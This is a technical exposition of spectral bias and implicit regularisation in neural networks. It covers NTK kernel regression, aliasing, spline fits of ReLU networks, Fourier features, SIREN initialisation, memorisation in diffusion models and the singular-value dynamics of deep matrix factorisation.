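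*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) applies kernel regression to deep networks through the neural tangent kernel (NTK). If a network has infinitely wide layers, a suitable random start and an initial output of zero, gradient descent on the squared loss to zero training error gives the same function as interpolation with the NTK. If the initial output isn't zero, the network ends at its initial function plus the minimum-norm fit to the remaining error. A bump in the initial function that lies entirely between observations therefore remains after training, because it doesn't affect the training error.

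### Ten points on a circle

If the wave cos(2θ) is observed at ten evenly spaced points on a circle (0°, 36°, 72° and so on), adding 10 to its frequency adds one whole turn between neighbouring points and changes none of the ten values. The frequencies 12, 22 and 32 therefore match the observations as well as 2 does, as do −8, −18 and −28, where the minus sign means that the wave runs round the circle in the opposite direction. Engineers call this aliasing. The nine-cycle wave that matched the one-cycle wave at eight points was another example.

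An exact fit can mix these waves in any amounts c_k that add up to 1. The mixture with the smallest norm has c_k proportional to λ_k, so each wave's share is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of the eigenvalues of all the waves that coincide at the ten points:

| Frequency | Share if λ = 1/k² | Share if λ = 1/k⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 99.5% |
| −8 | 5.5% | 0.39% |
| 12 | 2.4% | 0.08% |
| −18 | 1.1% | 0.02% |
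| All others | 3.5% | 0.01% |

The eigenvalues of a wide ReLU network fall roughly as 1/k² when gradient descent trains both layers, and as 1/k⁴ when it trains only the output weights. Using the exact eigenvalues that Basri and colleagues calculated, instead of the 1/k² rule, gives frequency 2 a share of about 94%. Strengthening the high-frequency inputs, as Tancik and colleagues did, makes the eigenvalues fall more slowly and gives the false waves larger shares.

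Both mixtures have zero training error, but they differ between the points. At 18°, halfway between the first two points, the true wave is 0.81, while the 1/k² mixture gives 0.65 and the 1/k⁴ mixture gives 0.80. The 0.65 is exactly the average of the two neighbouring observations, 1 and 0.31. This is because Σk²c_k² is proportional to the integral of the squared slope, which straight lines between the points minimise. The 1/k⁴ law corresponds in the same way to the integral of the squared second derivative.

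The order of learning does not affect this division. At the ten points, all these waves produce the same pattern of errors, and H has one eigenvalue for that pattern, proportional to the sum of their λ_k. The false eight-cycle wave therefore grows in proportion to the true two-cycle wave, and stopping early does not change their ratio. Spectral bias can make the network learn one pattern before another only if the two differ at the observed inputs.

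In this example, the minimum-norm fit contains none of the four-cycle wave discussed earlier, which is zero at all eight observed positions, because adding it would raise the norm without improving the fit. But if the true signal on the ten-point circle had been the twelve-cycle wave, the observations and the fit would have been the same, and 87.5% of the fit would have been in the wrong frequency.

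### Straight lines and smooth curves

The norm is easiest to picture for a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer. The network's output is a line with one kink per hidden unit. At each kink, the slope changes by the unit's output weight times the absolute value of its input weight.

Suppose that the input weights all have size 1, that only the output weights change, and that there are ν kinks per unit length. Over a short stretch dx, the curve needs a slope change of f″dx, and ν dx units can share it. The smallest sum of squared output weights gives each unit an equal part, f″/ν, so the stretch contributes (f″)²/ν dx. Gradient descent moves the output weights as little as possible, so it minimises

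$$\int \frac{f''(x)^2}{\nu(x)}\,dx.$$

Williams, Trager and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2019). When the initial offsets are uniformly distributed, the result is a cubic spline, a curve made of cubic pieces that meet at the observations with the same slope and second derivative. *Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) describes the same mechanism. In the kernel regime, training hardly moves the kinks but greatly alters how much the slope changes at each one, which spreads the curvature over many kinks.

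*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) connects this to networks of finite width. With m hidden units, the trained network differs from the minimising curve by an amount of order 1/√m, with high probability. The theorem applies after subtracting a suitable straight line from the data, and the minimised quantity is the curvature of the change from the initial function. The distribution of the initial weights determines how strongly curvature is penalised at each input. If the weights and offsets start uniformly distributed over the same range, as in PyTorch's default settings, the penalty is constant for inputs between −1 and 1 and the fit there is a cubic spline. If both start from a standard Gaussian distribution, the penalty at x = 2 is 25 times the penalty at x = 0, so the fit is stiffer far from the origin.

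Jin and Montúfar found a closed form for the fit when the network has several inputs, its input weights are spread evenly over all directions, and its offsets are uniform. The fit is the initial function plus a linear function and a term proportional to ‖x − x_j‖³ for each observation x_j. The added terms form a polyharmonic spline, a standard tool for interpolating scattered data, so this kind of network's predictions in the gaps can be computed without training it.

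Outside the kernel regime, the kinks move. Write a_i and b_i for the input weight and offset of unit i, and c_i for its output weight. Williams and colleagues showed that gradient flow never changes

$$\delta_i = c_i^2 - a_i^2 - b_i^2.$$

If the input weights start much larger than the output weights, δ_i is strongly negative, so the kinks stay where they are and the network ends at the smooth fit. If the output weights start much larger, δ_i is strongly positive, and the kinks travel and gather at observations where the error is large and has the opposite sign to the errors around it. The fit then tends toward straight segments with corners at the observations. Williams and colleagues fitted a sine curve with different values of δ and found that kinks clustered at the data points as δ grew. With one input, they saw no clear advantage for either kind of fit.

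A similar preference for straight segments appears in networks that keep their weights small. In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) asked how large the weights must be to produce a given function. The cost of a unit is ½(a_i² + c_i²), which is at least |a_i c_i|, the size of its slope change. Rescaling the two weights against each other makes the two sides equal without changing the unit's output, so the total cost is the sum of the slope changes. With infinitely many units allowed, the exact result is

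$$\max\Big(\int |f''(x)|\,dx,\ |f'(-\infty)+f'(\infty)|\Big).$$

Here f″ enters as an absolute value, whereas the kernel regime squares it. A square makes one sharp corner far more expensive than a gradual bend with the same total change of slope. With the absolute value they cost the same. Consider the four observations (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), and three curves through them:

| Curve | Value at x = 1.5 | Integral of \|f″\| | Integral of (f″)² |
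|---|---|---|---|
| Straight segments | 0.50 | 2 | infinite |
| Straight outside, a parabola from x = 1 to x = 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| Natural cubic spline | 0.35 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The cubic spline has the lowest value under the squared measure, while the straight segments and the parabola tie under the absolute-value measure. Straight segments always reach the minimum of the absolute-value measure, but other curves often do too. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 units on the same ten points, with a small penalty on the weights. Both networks reached the lowest possible value, 4.35, with different curves. Their theorem concerns training with such a penalty, so it doesn't by itself predict which fit plain gradient descent reaches.

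*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) extended the formula for the minimum weight norm to functions of several inputs. Each unit's kink then runs along a whole line or plane, so the formula first sums a high-order derivative of the function over each such line or plane, instead of integrating the curvature point by point.

Training with finite steps can also favour smoothness. According to Vardi, stochastic gradient descent with large steps keeps a weighted integral of |f″| bounded in ReLU networks with one input. But Vardi also reports that, for ReLU regression in general, no function of the weights describes which fit training selects. Even for a single ReLU unit trained from zero, any function of the weights that is always smallest at the fit reached by gradient flow must be constant everywhere except at zero. In that case, gradient flow still ends with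 a weight vector at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits the data exactly.

### When the smooth guess is accurate

None of these rules depends on whether the true function is smooth. Canatar and colleagues calculated the average error of kernel regression for a given target, so that one can see how much depends on the match between kernel and target. Let p_k be the power of the target in eigenfunction k, meaning its squared coefficient, and let σ² be the variance of random noise in the observations. For an exact fit to n randomly drawn observations, the expected squared error is

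$$E = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sum_k p_k\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+n\lambda_k}\right)^2+\gamma\sigma^2\right],\qquad \gamma=\sum_k\frac{n\lambda_k^2}{(\kappa+n\lambda_k)^2}.$$

The number κ solves the equation

$$\sum_k \frac{n\lambda_k}{n\lambda_k+\kappa} = n.$$

Each term in that last sum is the average fraction of component k that the fit recovers, so the fractions add up to the number of observations. This holds exactly for the ten-point circle, where the fractions within each of the ten sets of coinciding waves add up to 1. With n observations, a network can in effect learn n components' worth of the target, and the eigenvalues determine how it divides this total among the components.

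If a kernel has N equal eigenvalues and the rest are zero, it favours none of the N corresponding eigenfunctions over the others. With n noise-free observations, the average error is a fraction 1 − n/N of the target's power. For N = 1,000 and n = 100, the fit misses 90% of that power on average, however simple the target looks. Unequal eigenvalues reduce the error only if the target's power lies mainly in the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues.

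Canatar and colleagues call this match task-model alignment and measure it with the cumulative power

$$C(k) = \frac{\sum_{i\le k} p_i}{\sum_i p_i},$$

with the components in order of decreasing eigenvalue. If one target has a higher C(k) than another for every k, then without noise its error relative to its total power is lower at every number of observations. They tested this with the NTK of a two-layer network on two tasks from MNIST, separating 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same for both sets of images, but C(k) rose faster for 0s and 1s, and the error fell faster too. The formula matched the measured errors closely on both tasks.

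The formula comes from the replica method, a statistical physics technique that is not a rigorous proof. Its predictions matched trained networks with 50,000 hidden units until the number of observations became large for the network's size. Its practical use for missing data is limited because p_k describes the whole target, including the unobserved part. Canatar and colleagues could compute the alignment on MNIST because they had all the labels.

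More observations can make an exact fit worse. With N equal eigenvalues and noisy observations, the error grows without limit as n approaches N, where the fit has just enough components to reproduce the noise, and falls again once n exceeds N. Target components with zero eigenvalue also act as noise, since the kernel cannot represent them. A small penalty on the norm keeps the error finite, but if the noise is strong, the peak remains unless the penalty is large enough for the noise level.

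### Parity

The parity function is a standard case in which the smooth guess fails. It multiplies d inputs, each +1 or −1, so its value is −1 when an odd number of them are −1. Changing any one input reverses the sign, so every point has the opposite value from its nearest neighbours, and a fit that varies slowly from one point to the next is bound to be wrong.

Xu and colleagues used d = 10, which gives 1,024 possible inputs, and trained a network on 200 of them chosen at random. The Fourier transform of the full function is concentrated at the highest frequencies and vanishes toward frequency zero, but the transform of the 200 training points contained substantial low frequencies. This is aliasing again, as when a twelve-cycle wave looks like a two-cycle one. The trained network generalised badly to the other inputs, and its Fourier transform differed from the true one at almost all frequencies.

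The labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 are mostly low-frequency, and the training images alone gave nearly the same dominant frequencies as the training and test images together. The high-frequency part was so weak that its aliases had little effect. The preference for low frequencies therefore helps on these images but fails on parity, even though training error can reach zero in both cases.

### Stopping before the noise

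When the observations contain noise, an exact fit reproduces it, and the order of learning becomes useful. Rahaman and colleagues tested this on images of two MNIST digits, labelled 0 and 1. They added a wave sin(k‖x‖) to each label, where ‖x‖ is the overall magnitude of the image. They then trained the ReLU network from their ten-wave experiment on these noisy labels and measured its error against clean labels on separate images.

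Low-frequency noise worsened the predictions from the start of training, and more so at larger amplitudes. With high-frequency noise, the validation error fell to a low value early in training, then rose as the network fitted the noise. This minimum error was nearly the same regardless of the amplitude of the high-frequency noise.

To check that the rise came from the noise, they ran a second experiment with the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel instead of waves. These functions oscillate more as their eigenvalues get smaller, so their rank serves as a frequency. The added noise grew with the square of the rank. Validation error was lowest after about 200 training steps, when the network had fitted the true labels but little of the noise. Further training reduced the error on the noisy labels but raised it on the clean ones.

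For wide networks with one input, Jin and Montúfar describe the whole path. After t steps with step size proportional to h, the network is close to the curve that minimises

$$\sum_{j}\big(g(x_j)-y_j\big)^2+\frac{1}{ht}\int \frac{\big(g''(x)-f_0''(x)\big)^2}{\zeta(x)}\,dx,$$

where f₀ is the initial function and ζ depends on the distribution of the initial weights. This is a smoothing spline, which may miss the observations in exchange for less curvature, and the penalty on curvature shrinks as 1/t. Stopping early is therefore much like adding a smoothness penalty. The method only works if the signal is smoother than the noise, and someone has to know when to stop, for instance from clean observations set aside for the purpose.

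How much fitting noisy data exactly increases the error depends on the input dimension. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this for kernel methods in *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms*. If the dimension stays fixed while the number of observations grows, the error typically falls and then rises as regularisation weakens, and interpolation can fail to approach the true function. If the dimension grows with the number of observations, interpolation can keep the error at the best achievable order. The paper proves this for inputs on a sphere when the target's smoothness is below a certain threshold. Above the threshold, some levels of regularisation between the optimum and an exact fit give a much larger error. A coordinate network has two inputs whatever the image size, so the fixed-dimension case is the relevant one, and exact fits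 to noisy pixels are risky.

### Diffusion models

The contrast between early and late training matters most when the exact fit is useless. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Its network learns to do this by predicting how to remove noise added to real images. The best possible fit would generate copies of the training images, but practical models produce new images for much of their training.

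Urfin and colleagues traced the delay to the NTK's eigenvalues. The network trains on many noisy copies of each image, so its inputs form a cluster around each image. For n images of d pixels with m noisy copies each, the kernel matrix has two separate groups of eigenvalues. The large ones are of order nm/d and belong to patterns shared across the data set. The small ones are of order m, and their eigenvectors follow the differences between noisy copies of the same image. Fitting those differences leads to memorisation. Because learning time is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, memorisation starts later than the learning of shared patterns by a factor of about n/d, so doubling the number of images doubles the delay.

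They tested the link on 32 by 32 pixel greyscale photographs of faces, using the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. They kept only the r largest eigenvalues, which has nearly the same effect as stopping training early. As r increased, the images went from blurry to realistic. Copies of training images appeared only at a larger r, which grew in proportion to n, the number of training images. With few training images, however, copying began before the generated faces looked plausible, so the delay only helps when the data set is large enough.

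A U-Net, a type of convolutional network common in diffusion models, behaved similarly even though its kernel changed during training. Urfin and colleagues trained one on 256 faces with eight noisy versions of each. The fraction of generated images that were copies of training images rose from 0 to 0.86 during training, while the gap between the two groups of eigenvalues remained. When they added a penalty that suppressed the small-eigenvalue group, the network produced no copies in 10,000 steps, whereas about half of its images were copies without the penalty. The penalty did not increase the test error. Their theory assumes a fixed kernel, a single noise level and fixed noise draws, so the evidence for U-Nets is experimental.

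## What do sine activations change?

A coordinate network with ReLU activations usually returns a blurred copy of its training image because it learns high frequencies slowly. For inputs on an ordinary sphere, the time to learn a wave grows as the cube of its frequency, so a wave of 100 cycles takes a million times as long as a wave of one cycle. The exponent may differ for a flat image, but Tancik and colleagues traced the blur to the same rapid fall in the eigenvalues. Two remedies appeared in 2020, and both put sine waves into the network.

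### Fourier features

Raw coordinates also make the network treat equally spaced pairs of pixels differently in different parts of the image. A ReLU unit with an offset in effect receives the pair (x, 1), and the kernel depends on the angle between two such pairs. That angle is 5.7° for positions 0 and 0.1, but only 3.0° for positions 0.9 and 1.

Wrapping each coordinate v around a circle, as the pair cos(2πv) and sin(2πv), removes this unevenness. Tancik and colleagues generalised the idea by feeding the network many waves at once:

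$$\gamma(v) = \big[a_1\cos(2\pi b_1\cdot v),\ a_1\sin(2\pi b_1\cdot v),\ \dots,\ a_m\cos(2\pi b_m\cdot v),\ a_m\sin(2\pi b_m\cdot v)\big].$$

Each b_j is a frequency vector and each a_j a strength. Because cos α cos β + sin α sin β = cos(α − β), the dot product of two such lists is Σ a_j² cos(2πb_j·(v − v′)), which depends only on the difference between the positions. All the lists have the same length, and for inputs of equal length the kernel of a ReLU network is some function h of their dot product. The kernel for the whole network is therefore

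$$H(v,v') = h\Big(\sum_j a_j^2\cos\big(2\pi b_j\cdot(v-v')\big)\Big).$$

With sine activations, the network's kernel acts like a filter that spreads each observation over its surroundings in the same way everywhere. High frequencies b_j make this filter narrow in space, which makes the high-frequency eigenvalues larger relative to the others.

Tancik and colleagues set every a_j to 1 and drew the b_j at random. The test error depended mostly on the standard deviation of the b_j, whether the distribution was Gaussian, uniform, log-uniform or Laplacian. They scored images by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure on which 20 decibels (dB) means a typical error of a tenth of the full brightness range and 40 dB a hundredth. On the held-out pixels of natural photographs, the plain ReLU network scored 19.3 dB, the single wrapped circle 21.7 dB and Gaussian Fourier features 25.6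 dB. On images of text, which have more sharp edges, Gaussian Fourier features raised the score from the plain network's 18.4 dB to 30.5 dB.

They chose the standard deviation for each data set by testing candidates on separate images. When they let gradient descent adjust the frequencies b_j along with the weights, the frequencies barely changed and the results did not improve.

### SIREN

Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions*, replaced the activation itself. Each unit of their network, called SIREN for sinusoidal representation network, computes a sine, and the first layer returns

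$$\sin(\omega_0 W x + b).$$

The first layer acts like a Fourier feature mapping with trainable frequencies. For a signal with one coordinate running from −1 to 1, the layer's weights start uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. With the usual frequency scale ω₀ = 30, the highest-frequency unit starts with about 9.5 cycles across the signal.

The deeper layers can create higher frequencies, because a sine of a sine contains multiples of the original frequency. For example, sin(a sin x) contains the frequencies 1, 3, 5 and so on. The frequency-3 part is about 4% as strong as the frequency-1 part at a = 1, and 91% as strong at a = 3. The size of the inputs to each sine therefore controls how much the spectrum widens from layer to layer.

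Sitzmann and colleagues chose the starting weights to keep the input to each sine moderate. In a layer with n inputs, they drew each weight uniformly between −√(6/n) and √(6/n), which gives it a variance of 2/n. A sine that sweeps through many cycles has an output variance of 1/2, so the weighted sum entering the next sine has a variance of n · (2/n) · (1/2) = 1 at every depth. Implementations usually apply ω₀ in every layer and divide the later layers' weights by it, which leaves these sums unchanged.

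The argument is approximate. Morsali, Vaez and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Theory of Sinusoidal Activation Families for Implicit Neural Representations* that the distribution of a first-layer output depends on the unit's offset, contrary to a claim in the SIREN derivation. The scheme still worked well in practice. SIREN fitted a single image in a few hundred training steps and scored close to 30 dB on a 300-frame video, about 5 dB above a ReLU network.

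A network could in theory absorb the multiplier ω₀ into its weights. But when Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) fitted a high-resolution image in *FINER*, the accuracy differed between keeping ω₀ separate and absorbing it. A separate ω₀ also multiplies the gradient for the weights, so the same step in the weights changes the output more. As with the Hat activation, two networks that can represent the same functions may learn them at different speeds.

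### A low-pass filter with a movable edge

For a wide sine network with one hidden layer, the kernel has an explicit formula. de Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter (2022), in *Simple initialization and parametrization of sinusoidal networks via their kernel bandwidth*, derived it for Gaussian starting weights. Its main ingredient is the average of cos(ωw·(x − x′)) over the random weights w:

$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[\cos(\omega\,w\cdot(x-x'))\big] = e^{-\omega^2\|x-x'\|^2/2}.$$

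The kernel is this bell curve, apart from slowly varying factors and a term that contributes only constants and straight lines. The Fourier transform of a bell curve is another bell curve, so the eigenvalue at angular frequency k is proportional to e^(−k²/(2ω²)). Eigenvalues are nearly equal at frequencies well below ω and almost zero at frequencies far above it. The original SIREN draws its weights from a uniform distribution, which replaces the bell curve in the kernel with a sinc function, also a low-pass filter.

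The ten points on a circle from the previous section show what the width does to the gaps. The true signal is again cos(2θ), and the kernel is the bell curve in the angle between two points:

| ω | Time to learn frequency 4, relative to frequency 1 | Share of the fit at the true frequency | Prediction at 18° (truth: 0.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 100% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 99.9% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 96.5% | 0.75 |
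| 5 | 1.02 | 73.3% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 39.1% | 0.01 |

At ω = 5, the network learns all the patterns at nearly the same speed, so someone watching only the training error would conclude that the spectral bias had gone. The predictions between the points have become much worse, because false waves, such as those at frequencies 8 and 12, now lie within the band or near its edge. The network still favours low frequencies, but the eigenvalues start to fall at a frequency that we cannot distinguish from a lower one using the ten observations. Morsali and colleagues likewise conclude that periodic activations ease spectral bias but "do not eliminate it".

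Beyond the edge, the eigenvalues also fall faster than they do for ReLU. Ghosh and colleagues note that eigenvalues shrink as a power of the frequency for activations like ReLU and exponentially for smooth activations. Sine is smooth, so a well-placed edge strongly suppresses false high frequencies, but the network also takes extremely long to learn any true frequencies beyond the edge.

Fourier features do not necessarily give the same kernel eigenvalue tail as sine activations. *Physics-Informed Sinusoidal Representation Networks for Damage Identification* (2026), a study of networks that model ultrasonic waves in structures, compares the kernels of a SIREN and a tanh network with Fourier features before training. At the wavelength the task required, both kernels had eigenvalues of about a thousandth of the largest. At shorter wavelengths, the SIREN's eigenvalues decayed while those of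 the tanh network stayed flat, and the tanh network kept a residual error there.

De Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter tested whether sine networks act as filters by training them on an image made of two waves, one with 32 cycles across the image and one with 128. The final training loss was at one of three levels, depending on whether a network had learned neither wave, only the slower one, or both. Networks began to learn the slower wave efficiently at about ω = 4 and the faster one at about ω = 16, so the researchers suggested setting ω to an eighth of the highest frequency in the signal.

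The untrained kernel cannot explain that factor of eight. With positions running from −1 to 1, the wave of 128 cycles has an angular frequency of about 402. At ω = 16, the bell curve gives it an eigenvalue about e^(−316) times the largest, so a network with exactly that kernel would never learn it. Either the kernel must therefore have changed during training, or the approximation leaves out something important. De Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter saw networks drop from one loss level to a lower one partway through training. For small ω, the first-layer weights grew, which has the same effect as raising ω.

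### What an infinitely wide band does to missing pixels

The last row of the table is close to a general limit. Li, Wang and Meng (2023), in *Regularize implicit neural representation by itself*, derived it for Fourier features with Gaussian frequencies of scale δ. As the number of features grows, the dot product of two inputs approaches the average of cos(b·(x − x′)) over the random frequencies, which is again a bell curve. Up to a constant factor in the exponent, the kernel becomes

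$$H(x,x') = h\big(e^{-\delta^2\|x-x'\|^2}\big).$$

As δ grows without limit, the bell curve stays at 1 when the two positions coincide and goes to 0 for any two different positions. In the limit, the kernel matrix has h(1) along its diagonal and h(0) everywhere else. In the formula for the exact fit, f(x) = Σ a_j H(x, x_j), each observation then contributes a_j h(0) at every unobserved position, so the prediction is h(0) Σ a_j at every missing pixel.

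To find Σ a_j, use the condition that the fit equals y_i at each observed position:

$$\big(h(1)-h(0)\big)\,a_i + h(0)\sum_j a_j = y_i.$$

Adding up these n equations gives (h(1) + (n − 1)h(0)) Σ a_j = Σ y_j, so the value at every missing pixel is

$$\frac{h(0)\sum_j y_j}{h(1)+(n-1)\,h(0)}.$$

If h(0) is positive and there are many observations, the fit sets the missing pixels close to the average of the observed pixels. If h(0) is zero, it sets them to zero, as happens when each pixel has its own parameter. The training error is zero in both cases. Li and colleagues computed the kernel fit for a 256 by 256 photograph with half its pixels missing at random, and at δ = 900 all the missing pixels had the same value.

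The off-diagonal entries of the kernel matrix determine both how evenly a network learns and how far each observation's influence extends. If the diagonal entries of an n × n kernel matrix are all equal, the variance of its eigenvalues is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries divided by n. *Understanding NTK Variance in Implicit Neural Representations* (Ou and Zhuang, 2025) uses a version of this identity to explain why several architectures converge faster. It proves that, on a regular grid, sufficiently many Fourier features of sufficiently large bandwidth reduce the average similarity between inputs, and that larger bandwidths reduce it more. Smaller off-diagonal entries bring the eigenvalues closer together, which weakens spectral bias. But if these entries are all zero, training on the observed pixels no longer changes the predictions for the missing ones.

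FINER, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses the activation sin((|x| + 1)x), which oscillates faster away from zero, and draws the offsets from a wide range so that many units start where it oscillates quickly. Widening the range strengthens the kernel's diagonal, so the training points interfere less with one another. Liu and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one when every pixel is known. But by the argument above, widening the range far enough would leave missing pixels with little information from their neighbours.

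### Fewer pixels call for a lower frequency setting

The kernel has to be wide enough to bridge the distance between observations. In an image with 90% of its pixels missing at random, the typical spacing between known pixels is about 2.2 times as large as with 50% missing. Li and colleagues fitted the photograph at several missing rates and found that the best ω₀ for SIREN and the best δ for the kernel with Fourier features both fell as the missing rate rose.

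De Avila Belbute-Peres and Kolter also found that the best ω was lower when they hid half the points of a signal in a checkerboard pattern. For a photograph, the best ω was 16 for predicting the hidden half and 32 for fitting all the pixels. For two audio clips, it dropped from 15,000 to 8,000 and from 32,000 to 16,000. On the photograph, a network with a higher ω reached the same training loss but added visible noise to the sky.

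These results concern gaps spread evenly over the signal. If one part of an image is densely sampled and another has large holes, no single ω₀ suits both, so Li and colleagues add a learned penalty.

### Depth widens the band

ω₀ does not fix the band on its own, because every further sine layer can add multiples of the frequencies it receives. Combette, Venaille and Pustelnik (2025), in *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network*, calculated what happens in the limit of wide, deep networks. With the original SIREN weights, the variance of the output's slope with respect to position grows by a factor of about 1.2 per layer. Between 4 and 32 layers, that makes the untrained function roughly 13 times as steep. The average kernel eigenvalue also grows exponentially with depth, so deep networks train quickly but start with strong high frequencies that the target may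 not contain.

Their alternative draws the hidden weights between −√(3/n) and √(3/n) and sets the offsets to zero. The slope then keeps the same typical size at every depth, while the inputs to the sines shrink slowly from layer to layer. For small inputs a sine is almost a straight line, so it adds few new frequencies, as in sin(a sin x) for small a. In networks of 4 to 32 layers, most of the starting spectrum stayed below ω₀. Combette and colleagues could not explain why the slow shrinkage balances the widening so well.

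To test interpolation, they trained networks with ten hidden layers on a 128 by 128 version of an image and evaluated them on a 512 by 512 grid. Most competing networks, including some with other periodic activations, produced high-frequency noise between the training pixels, while the new initialisation kept the features sharp. They recommend setting ω₀ to the Nyquist frequency, the highest frequency that the sampling can determine. The earlier advice for fully sampled pictures was an eighth of that value, so ω₀ has to be chosen to suit the network's depth and starting weights.

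### The spectral bottleneck

If the kernel stayed constant, a network would miss only the target's frequencies outside the band. But in *Spectral Bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks*, Chandravamsi, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) found that a SIREN can miss the whole signal. They made eight artificial signals of 150,000 samples each, S1 to S8, with progressively less low-frequency content. The network's accuracy declined from S1 to S4 and then collapsed. For the later signals, its output was close to zero at nearly all frequencies, including those it should have been able to learn.

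Recorded sounds gave the same contrast. After 30,000 passes through the data, a SIREN with four hidden layers reached 59.4 dB on a mostly low-frequency clip of Bach. On a high-frequency clip, tetris.wav, it reached 13.4 dB, the same score as an all-zero output. In separate trials, none of a larger network, a different ω₀ or a different learning-rate schedule fixed this. The best input scaling raised the score only to about 23.5 dB. Several other coordinate networks, including FINER, also stayed near 13.5 dB on this clip.

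In a smaller experiment, Chandravamsi and colleagues recorded the kernel while training a network on targets made of three waves, with 2¹⁶ samples. When the waves lay at 25%, 50% and 75% of the Nyquist frequency, the network learned them, and the kernel's weight at those frequencies rose steadily. When they lay at 85%, 90% and 95%, the output stayed near zero and the kernel's weight fell during training. The exponential formula assumes a constant kernel, so it leaves out the part of training where this failure arises. The researchers propose that the spectrum of the signals inside the network doesn't match that of the target, which leads to weight updates that hardly affect the high frequencies and also prevent learning at the low ones. The experiments support the link to this mismatch, but they are not a derivation of why the low frequencies fail too.

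The proposed fix, called WINNER, adds Gaussian noise to the starting weights of the first two layers. In the second layer, noise of scale s has approximately the same effect as multiplying ω₀ by √(1 + ds²/2), where d is the number of inputs to the layer. The noise therefore widens the band once more, by an amount that depends on the average frequency of the target. The scores below are averages over eleven audio clips, together with those for the two clips above:

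| Network | tetris.wav | Bach | Average of 11 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 13.4 dB | 59.4 dB | 34.8 dB |
| SIREN with Fourier features | 38.1 dB | 41.8 dB | 44.0 dB |
| FINER++ (wider range of offsets) | 52.2 dB | 62.2 dB | 56.5 dB |
| SIREN with WINNER | 62.7 dB | 60.5 dB | 64.5 dB |

Other groups have proposed further changes to the starting weights. *Improving Accuracy and Efficiency of Implicit Neural Representations* (Chandravamsi, Shenoy and Frankel, 2025) lists one method that limits the size of the hidden weights to control the band, and another that multiplies all weights except the last layer's by a constant.

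All the scores in the table measure the fit at the training samples, not how well the networks would fill gaps. Choosing the noise scale also relies on knowing the target's spectrum. With missing data, one would have to estimate that spectrum from the observed samples, and aliasing could distort the estimate.

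## Why does deep matrix factorisation add one rank at a time?

In a coordinate network, the kernel links observed positions to unobserved ones before training begins. A factorised matrix whose weights start close to zero has almost no such links at first. The links form during training, along the patterns the matrix already contains, which gives strong patterns a growing advantage over weak ones.

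### How factors spread a correction

Let α be the typical size of the small random initial weights in the full-size factors W₁ to W_L, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to their product W. For squared error, G contains the current error in each observed cell and zero elsewhere.

Without factorisation (L = 1), gradient flow gives dW/dt = −G, so a cell without an observation never moves. With two factors, the chain rule gives dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ and dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG, and the product changes at the rate

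$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\big(W_2W_2^{\top}G + G\,W_1^{\top}W_1\big).$$

Suppose the only observation is in row i and column j. The term W₂W₂ᵀG then changes all of column j, and the term GW₁ᵀW₁ changes all of row i. A third factor adds the term W₃W₃ᵀGW₁ᵀW₁, which changes every entry in the matrix. Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár (2021), in *Depth Without the Magic*, illustrated this with an 11-by-11 matrix and one observation at its centre. At depth 1, gradient descent changed only the central entry, while at depth 2 and above it also changed unobserved entries.

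The formula becomes simpler if the factors start out balanced, which means that neighbouring factors satisfy

$$W_{j+1}^{\top}W_{j+1} = W_jW_j^{\top}.$$

This holds approximately when all the weights start near zero. The matrices around G are then powers of WWᵀ and WᵀW:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big(WW^{\top}\big)^{\frac{j-1}{L}}\,G\,\big(W^{\top}W\big)^{\frac{L-j}{L}}.$$

How a correction spreads therefore depends only on the current W. This is a simple form of the feature-learning regime, with a kernel that starts near zero and grows with the matrix.

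### The equation for a singular value

Write u_r and v_r for the column and row of scores in the pattern with singular value σ_r. Both are unit vectors, so turning them slightly doesn't change σ_r, and the rate of change of σ_r is u_rᵀ(dW/dt)v_r. Each of the L terms in the sum above contributes the same power of σ_r to this rate. Arora and colleagues thus obtained

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt} = L\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/L}\,p_r, \qquad p_r = -u_r^{\top}G\,v_r.$$

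The pull p_r is the pattern's alignment with the negative gradient. It equals the rate at which the loss would fall if the pattern grew.

The power of σ_r is easiest to see with numbers in place of matrices. Suppose σ is the product of L equal numbers w, so σ = w^L. A small change in one of them changes σ by w^(L−1) times as much, and the gradient for that number contains the same factor. Multiplying the two factors gives w^(2L−2), which is σ^(2−2/L), and adding the contributions of all L numbers multiplies this by L. The exponent 2−2/L is 0 at depth 1, 1 at depth 2, 4/3 at depth 3 and 3/2 at depth 4, and it approaches 2 as depth increases.

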